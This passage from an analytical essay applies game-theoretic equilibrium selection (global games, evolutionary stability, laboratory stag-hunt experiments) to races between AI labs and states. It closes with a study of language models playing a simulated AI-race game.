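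This problem affects only some stag hunts. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) reports that the form of the errors never matters when each player has two actions and all the players are in the same position. This objection therefore does not apply to the cut-off of 1/n for identical labs. When players have two actions each but are in different positions, the form of the errors can matter only if there are at least three players.

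*Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2023) analyses an example with three players in a ring. Each player can join a project at cost c. A player who joins gets 1 if both neighbours join, 0.6 if only the neighbour on one side does, 0.2 if only the neighbour on the other side does, and nothing if neither does. Whatever form the errors take, everyone joins if c is below 0.4 and nobody joins if c is above 0.533. Between those values, the outcome depends on the form of the errors.

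The two cut-offs come from the order in which the players become willing to join, with each player equally likely to be first, second or third. The first can count on nobody, the second on one neighbour, worth either 0.6 or 0.2, and the third on both neighbours, worth 1 together. If the errors usually make the second player's neighbour the more valuable one, joining is worth an average of (0 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.533. If they usually make it the less valuable one, the average is 0.4. Labs that depend on one another to different degrees could be in this position, and an analyst would then need to know how their mistakes were related as well as how uncertain they were.

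A more radical objection applies even to two equal players. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, argue that players settle on the risk-dominant outcome only because of the particular doubts that Carlsson and van Damme introduced. Their example is a version of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Two players each gain 0.4 if they act together, and a player who acts alone loses 0.6, so doing nothing is risk-dominant. At first, both players think these payoffs and a quite different set are equally likely. One player then learns the true payoffs, and their computers exchange automatic confirmations until a message is lost. Each message has a 50% chance of being lost.

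Suppose the other possibility was that acting would never be worthwhile. A player who receives no message then does nothing. A player who gets no reply thinks it twice as likely that their own message was lost as that the reply was, so they also do nothing, and the same reasoning applies however many messages get through. If the other possibility was that acting would always be worthwhile, similar reasoning leads both players to act. Both results hold even if the players have confirmed the true payoffs to each other a hundred times.

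Earlier work by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris contains a reply to this. If the true payoffs were very likely from the start, doubts of this kind can force players into the risk-dominant outcome but not out of it. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this matters when there is a known initial stage with agreed probabilities. But they are concerned with situations where the players simply have beliefs about one another, which seems to describe rival governments better.

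### When one player needs more reassurance

Inequality causes a problem even when there are only two players and risk dominance gives a definite answer. Suppose player 1 loses 9 by unilaterally abandoning mutual restraint and 1 by unilaterally abandoning mutual racing, while player 2 loses 1 and 3 respectively. Restraint is risk-dominant, because 9 × 1 = 9 is larger than 1 × 3 = 3. But to prefer restraint, player 1 needs to be only a little more than 10 per cent confident that player 2 will show restraint, while player 2 needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that player 1 will.

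Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) give an equivalent test. Mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the two required levels of confidence add up to less than 100 per cent. Here they add up to 85 per cent, so player 1's willingness makes up for player 2's caution.

This undermines the simplest reason for expecting the risk-dominant outcome. If each player treats the other's two actions as equally likely, player 1 will show restraint and player 2 will race, which is not an equilibrium. In a global game both show restraint, but only because player 2 knows how little reassurance player 1 needs. When player 2 is undecided, it can be more than 75 per cent confident that player 1 will show restraint. A government has no such reason for confidence if it thinks its rival is as wary as itself.

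Basteck and colleagues show that the same test works for any number of players if success requires all of them. For n identical players it gives the cut-off of 1/n. Suppose four labs each need to be 5 per cent confident that all the others will show restraint, and a fifth needs to be 75 per cent confident. The total is 95 per cent, so the global game selects restraint. If the first four each need 10 per cent, which is still low, the total is 115 per cent and the game selects racing.

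### A leader and a laggard

Inequality can also stop the game from being a stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pauses are temporary, so a state that pauses may still win, but racing improves its chances. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which harms both states. The model's other parameters are the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning (W), the harm from a catastrophe (C) and the uncertainty about how far capability determines the winner (σ). A safe win is worth 1 and, if W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0.

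Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds". Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. Trust is a stag hunt, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The next table uses the paper's formulas with W = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 1, so a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Leader's best choice | Laggard's best choice | World |
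|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Same as its rival | Same as its rival | Trust |
| 0.1 | 62% | Same as its rival | Race | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 73% | Pause | Race | Subversion |

When the states are equal, each gets 0.5 if both pause and about 0.28 if both race. A state that races alone gets 0.48, and one that pauses alone gets 0.22. This is a stag hunt in which racing is risk-dominant, because a state prefers to pause only if it is at least about 70 per cent confident that its rival will pause too.

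At a gap of 0.2, the laggard races even if it is certain that the leader will pause. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent, which is worth the added danger. The leader pauses even if the laggard races, because it is more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. The game stops being a stag hunt at a much smaller gap of about 0.055, where the leader has a 57 per cent chance of winning if both pause. Above that gap, the laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader races too until the gap reaches about 0.15.

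These results depend on the cost of catastrophe, C. If C is 3, both states pause at all three gaps. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher. But in *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), an essay about the paper, they say they want only to show that a pause can be in a state's own interest, not to predict one. Even between equal states, the game is a stag hunt only when C is between about 0.76 and 2.16. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise has two equilibria only when the maximum risk from unsafe development is between about 52 and 92 per cent.

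Firms can sometimes cooperate even when the one behind keeps racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, the firm behind always races, while the leader advances its technology a chosen distance ahead of safety and then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. If the rival catches up, both firms pause, provided their technology is not too far ahead of safety. Whether a firm holds back therefore depends on who is ahead, which a single choice between restraining and racing cannot capture.

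### Whether two players are enough

Defenders of two-player models can reply that few actors matter. Roussel and colleagues accept that there are several powers, but justify modeling only two by saying that computing infrastructure and talent are extremely concentrated. If the United States and China can each control their own companies, a model of two states may be accurate enough, and the four rules then give the same answer.

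This reply assumes that everyone on the other side will make the same choice, as does Güth's product rule. Suppose a state needs 70 per cent confidence in its rival to pause, as in the equal case above, and the rival's restraint depends on four companies that are each 90 per cent likely to comply. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all four will comply is only 66 per cent, so the state should race. If their government can make them act together, and the chance that they comply is still 90 per cent, the state should pause.

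Roussel and colleagues list other omissions. More states may become capable of building superintelligence, which they expect would make a pause harder to sustain. Governments also respond to domestic politics, and an American administration facing an election every four years may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. Their model also ends when one state succeeds, but the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence.

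## Whether evolutionary selection applies to a few states and labs

The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that some process leads the actors to the risk-dominant outcome. In a global game, players reach it by reasoning about one another's doubts. In evolutionary models, players need only adjust to what others have been doing, and they occasionally make mistakes. This process is easiest to follow in a large population. With only a few players, the outcome depends heavily on how they adjust and which mistakes they make.

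### How rare errors select an equilibrium

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which strategies that are currently doing well spread, while random mutations keep disturbing it. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), different players take part in each round. They know only part of what earlier players did, choose the best reply to it and sometimes make a mistake. A population that reached either equilibrium of a stag hunt would stay there if nobody made mistakes, but mistakes move it between the two. As mistakes become very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

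Suppose 100 players each do better by hunting stag only if at least 60 per cent of the others hunt it too. After any errors, they adjust one at a time until nobody wants to change. If everyone hunts stag, 40 simultaneous errors can tip the population into hunting hare, because only 59 of the other 99 players, just under 60 per cent, are then hunting stag alongside each remaining stag hunter. If everyone hunts hare, it takes 60 errors to tip the population into hunting stag. When errors are independent and equally likely, 40 of them are far more likely than 60, so the hare equilibrium, which is also the risk-dominant one, lasts much longer.

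At a 10 per cent error rate, the probability of 40 or more errors in one period is about 3 in 10^15. If the players chose once a day, a population that began by hunting stag would keep doing so for roughly a trillion years before that many errors occurred in one period.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone else, and that evolutionary forces matter more when players interact with only a few neighbours. If the 100 players stand in a circle and each responds only to the two people beside them, a player hunts stag only if both neighbours do, because one out of two is less than the required 60 per cent. Two adjacent players who switch to hare by mistake will both stay with it, and the change can then spread round the whole circle. At a 10 per cent error rate,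 the chance that some adjacent pair will err in a given period is about 60 per cent.

### From 100 players to five or two

The leading AI companies are few enough to resemble one of Ellison's neighbourhoods, so selection among them need not be slow. With five labs and the same 60 per cent requirement, a lab holds back only if at least three of the other four do. Two simultaneous errors can end restraint, and three can end a race. At a 10 per cent error rate, there is an 8 per cent chance in each period that two or more labs will err. If the labs reconsider their policies every six months, the chance of this happening at least once in ten years is 82 per cent. At a 1 per cent error rate, that chance is only 2 per cent, so the labs will very probably still be doing what they did at the start.

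Restraint is much more fragile if it works only when all five labs take part. One error can then end restraint, while ending a race takes at least four. This is true however little racing is worth, as long as it is worth something. A rule that selects the outcome that takes more errors to end therefore selects racing, even where all four of the rules that van Damme and Carlsson compared would select restraint.

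With two players, a single error can upset either equilibrium. If one hunter switches by mistake, the outcome depends on whether that hunter switches back before the other follows. Equally likely errors therefore favor neither equilibrium, whatever a hare is worth, as long as it is worth less than a share of the stag.

### Why the kind of error matters

The risk-dominant outcome prevails again, even with two players, if mistakes are rarer when they lose the player more. Under the logit rule, the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the loss. With a hare worth 0.6, a hunter loses 0.4 by mistakenly abandoning a stag hunt and 0.6 by mistakenly abandoning a hare hunt. Suppose each 0.1 of loss divides the odds of a mistake by about 2.7. The mistake that breaks up a stag hunt is then about seven times as likely as the one that breaks up a hare hunt. If the hunters reconsider one at a time,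 they spend 88 per cent of their time both hunting hare. If each 0.05 of loss divides the odds by the same amount, mistakes are rarer still and the figure rises to 98 per cent.

Ille's *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions under Random Matching* argues that Young's predictions still hold when errors depend on the losses they cause, provided the payoffs have a certain symmetry or only relative losses matter. A leading state and a lagging one may not meet either condition.

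Errors towards stag may also naturally be more common than errors towards hare. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, consider a game in which two stag hunters get 8 each and two hare hunters get 6 each. When the choices differ, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing, so hunting stag again requires 60 per cent confidence that the other player will too. Many economists interpret the errors in these models as experiments. On that interpretation, players who are all hunting stag have little reason to experiment because they already get the highest payoff in the game, while hare hunters may try stag in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium.

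Bergin and Lipman show that the prediction can reverse if error rates differ between the two equilibria. In a large population, stag wins if the error rate near the stag equilibrium is smaller than the error rate near the hare equilibrium raised to the power of 3/2. If hare hunters experiment 1 per cent of the time, for example, stag hunters must do so less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Because the prediction concerns what happens as both rates approach zero, the rate among stag hunters has to fall faster, so a fixed ratio between the two is not enough. More generally, Bergin and Lipman prove that any long-run outcome that is possible without errors can be the prediction for some choice of very small error rates. A definite prediction therefore requires an explanation of when and why players make mistakes.

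Both patterns are plausible for AI companies. A lab that misreads a rival's progress and abandons restraint may lose less than one that stops mid-race, which favours racing. But labs that dislike a race may try pausing, while labs content with shared restraint have less reason to try racing. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run could count as an experiment with pausing.

### Imitation in a population of AI developers

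Han and colleagues apply evolutionary game theory to AI directly, using imitation instead of best replies. In their model, 100 developers race in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers compare their average payoffs and tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more. In the paper's main setting, a developer comparing itself with another copies the other's strategy 73 per cent of the time if the other's payoff is 10 points higher, and 27 per cent of the time if it is 10 points lower. New strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives.

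Han and colleagues find that the length of the race strongly affects which developers take over. A short race falls in the dilemma zone if the chance of disaster is 60 per cent and unsafe development is 50 per cent faster, so unsafe developers take over. In a very long race, safe and conditionally safe developers take over because the prize is small compared with what developers earn along the way.

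Long races can produce too much safety by the paper's standard. Suppose each round brings a benefit of 4 to share, safe work costs 1 and nobody detects unsafe work. Developers would earn more if all were unsafe until the chance of disaster reached 50 per cent, but conditional safety is already risk-dominant at 25 per cent. Han and colleagues think policy should encourage risk-taking between those two levels. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

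Adding competitors makes short races more dangerous. Social learning favours safety only if the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent when each race has two developers, and above 94 per cent when it has five.

Shrinking the population has a similar effect. Han and colleagues' condition for risk dominance assumes a large population, but their imitation rule also works for small ones. Counting only the final prize, safety has the advantage among five developers who race in pairs if the chance of disaster is above 85 per cent. With three developers, the chance must be above 90 per cent, and with two, disaster must be nearly certain. Imitators tend to copy whoever did better, and a safe developer does worse than the unsafe one it has just raced. With two developers, that is the only comparison available, because there is no other pair that could be seen doing well by being safe together.

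The same is true of the two-player stag hunt, in which a player who hunts hare always does better than one who hunts stag alone. The table shows which equilibrium each way of adjusting favours when errors are very rare. Hare is risk-dominant when a hare is worth 0.6, and stag is when it is worth 0.4.

| How two players adjust | Hare worth 0.6 | Hare worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply, with equally likely errors | Neither | Neither |
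| Best reply, with costly errors rarer | Hare | Stag |
| Best reply, with experiments dying out faster among stag hunters | Stag | Stag |
| Copying whoever earned more | Hare | Hare |

Only one of the four ways agrees with risk dominance in both columns.

### Selection among states and companies

Few writers have argued directly about whether evolutionary models suit AI competition. Han and colleagues justify theirs by arguing that data on the AI race are hard to get, and present it as a baseline for later work. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) use a similar model as a benchmark for language models' behaviour. They warn that games between prompted language models are not samples from an evolutionary population.

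International relations scholars have had an older version of this dispute. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states behave alike, partly because they copy successful rivals and partly because those that do badly suffer for it. But Waltz also observed that states die much less often than firms. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), found that violent state death had become very rare since 1945, and that the states most at risk had been buffers between two rivals. A state's location can therefore lead to its death whatever strategy it follows. If superintelligence gave one state a decisive advantage, the loser of an AI race might be an exception to this record of survival, but selection requires repeated eliminations over time.

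Selection by elimination is more plausible for companies than for states, because a lab that falls behind can lose customers, staff and investors. Selection can also happen without eliminating anyone, if players copy strategies that succeed. AI companies that are only months behind one another can do this quickly. Young's model fits governments better than it may seem, since a new administration is a new player that learns from an incomplete record of what others have done. The main difficulty is that this record contains no completed race to superintelligence.

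Foresight is a bigger problem for the analogy. The players in these models respond to the present or the past, and do not consider how others will respond to them. Suppose two hunters are both hunting hare, worth 0.6 each, and one of them knows that the other copies the last move. If that hunter switches to stag, he loses 0.6 in the first period and gains 0.4 in every period after that, so he is ahead by the third period. A single player among 100 would not gain by switching, because the others would not change what they did. Having few players can therefore help restraint. Irving's conditional pause relies on similar foresight, provided the company can withstand pausing alone for a while.

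A catastrophe could also end the game before selection has finished. Suppose five labs are racing, with the 60 per cent requirement and 10 per cent error rate used above. Three or more will err at the same time about once in 117 periods. If each period of racing carries a 5 per cent risk of an irreversible disaster, the disaster will come after 20 periods on average. Where the labs start and how soon the first serious error comes then matter much more than the share of time they would spend in each equilibrium over an unlimited future.

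### What small groups do in experiments

In some ways, laboratory subjects are closer to AI labs than a large evolving population is, because they are few, they learn from experience and nobody eliminates them. Dal Bó and colleagues added their own experiment to their pooled data. In the main version, 70 Brown University students played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Two stag hunters got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60 each, while the payoffs when the two players chose differently varied from game to game.

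Risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, choosing it required only 47 per cent confidence that the other player would too, but just 40 per cent of subjects chose it by the last round. In another game it required 80 per cent confidence, yet half chose it. Groups playing the same game also diverged. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, more than 90 per cent of one group ended up choosing it, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of another. This looks more like the influence of history than selection of a single outcome.

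Whether subjects played one game or many also mattered. One of the 16 games required 62 per cent confidence, close to the 60 per cent in the example above, and the share choosing stag fell from 47 to 20 per cent over its 15 rounds. When other students played only that game, the share rose with experience to a high level, even though stag wasn't risk-dominant. Giving subjects five actions instead of two made little difference, so the complexity of playing many games may not be the explanation.

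Dal Bó and colleagues excluded treatments in which players could talk beforehand or kept the same partner throughout, but rival labs can talk and do face the same competitors repeatedly. Among the earlier experiments in which stag required 80 per cent confidence, people chose it more often where they could expect to meet the same partner more times. This suggests that a few companies facing one another for years might cooperate more than strangers would, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

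Payoffs that change from round to round, as those of AI labs presumably do, need not push people towards the risk-dominant choice. In a 2018 experiment, groups of eight played 100 rounds with a different value for the hare each time. A successful stag hunt was worth 500 and a failed one 100, and each person's payoff was the average from playing against the other seven. Some groups saw the exact value of the hare, while in others each person saw a private estimate, as in a global game. In theory, people with private estimates should give up on stag once a hare seems to be worth more than 300. Participants in both versions came close to a rule of hunting stag whenever a successful hunt was worth more than the hare. Estimated personal cut-offs ranged from 344 to 504 with exact information and from 289 to 511 with private estimates. Groups whose members began with low cut-offs tended to keep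 them, so early expectations mattered here too.

Pham and colleagues test seven language models in a game designed to resemble an AI race. In each round of the two-player version, a company gets 1.4 points more from unsafe development than from safe development, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe companies get 2 points each, while two safe ones get 1 each, so a single round is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. At the end of the game, the company that has made more progress wins 100 points but may lose everything, and the probability of that loss rises with the share of rounds in which it was unsafe.

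Over the whole race, this can create a stag hunt. A race lasts nine rounds on average. Suppose each company makes the same choice in every round, and a company that is always unsafe faces the maximum risk, a 60 per cent chance of losing everything if it wins or ties. Two safe companies then expect 59 points each, and two unsafe companies expect 27 each. If only one is unsafe, it expects 49 points and its rival expects 5. Unsafe development is risk-dominant in this case, but safe development is risk-dominant if the maximum risk is 90 per cent. The most common strategy in the evolutionary benchmark changes in a similar way, from starting unsafe and then copying the rival when the maximum risk is 60 per cent to starting safe and then copying when it is 90 per cent.

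Human players did not clearly follow this pattern. Pham and colleagues report that Domingos and Han's earlier experiment found no clear difference in its planned comparison between the 60 and 90 per cent conditions. Later unsafe choices were instead associated with the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move.

The language models had no common strategy. Models that made unsafe choices about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, their rivals' moves and being ahead or behind. Some could recall the rules but could not keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Changing how the models had to label their answers could also change what they did next. Unsafe choices did not become steadily more or less common as groups grew from three to five players.
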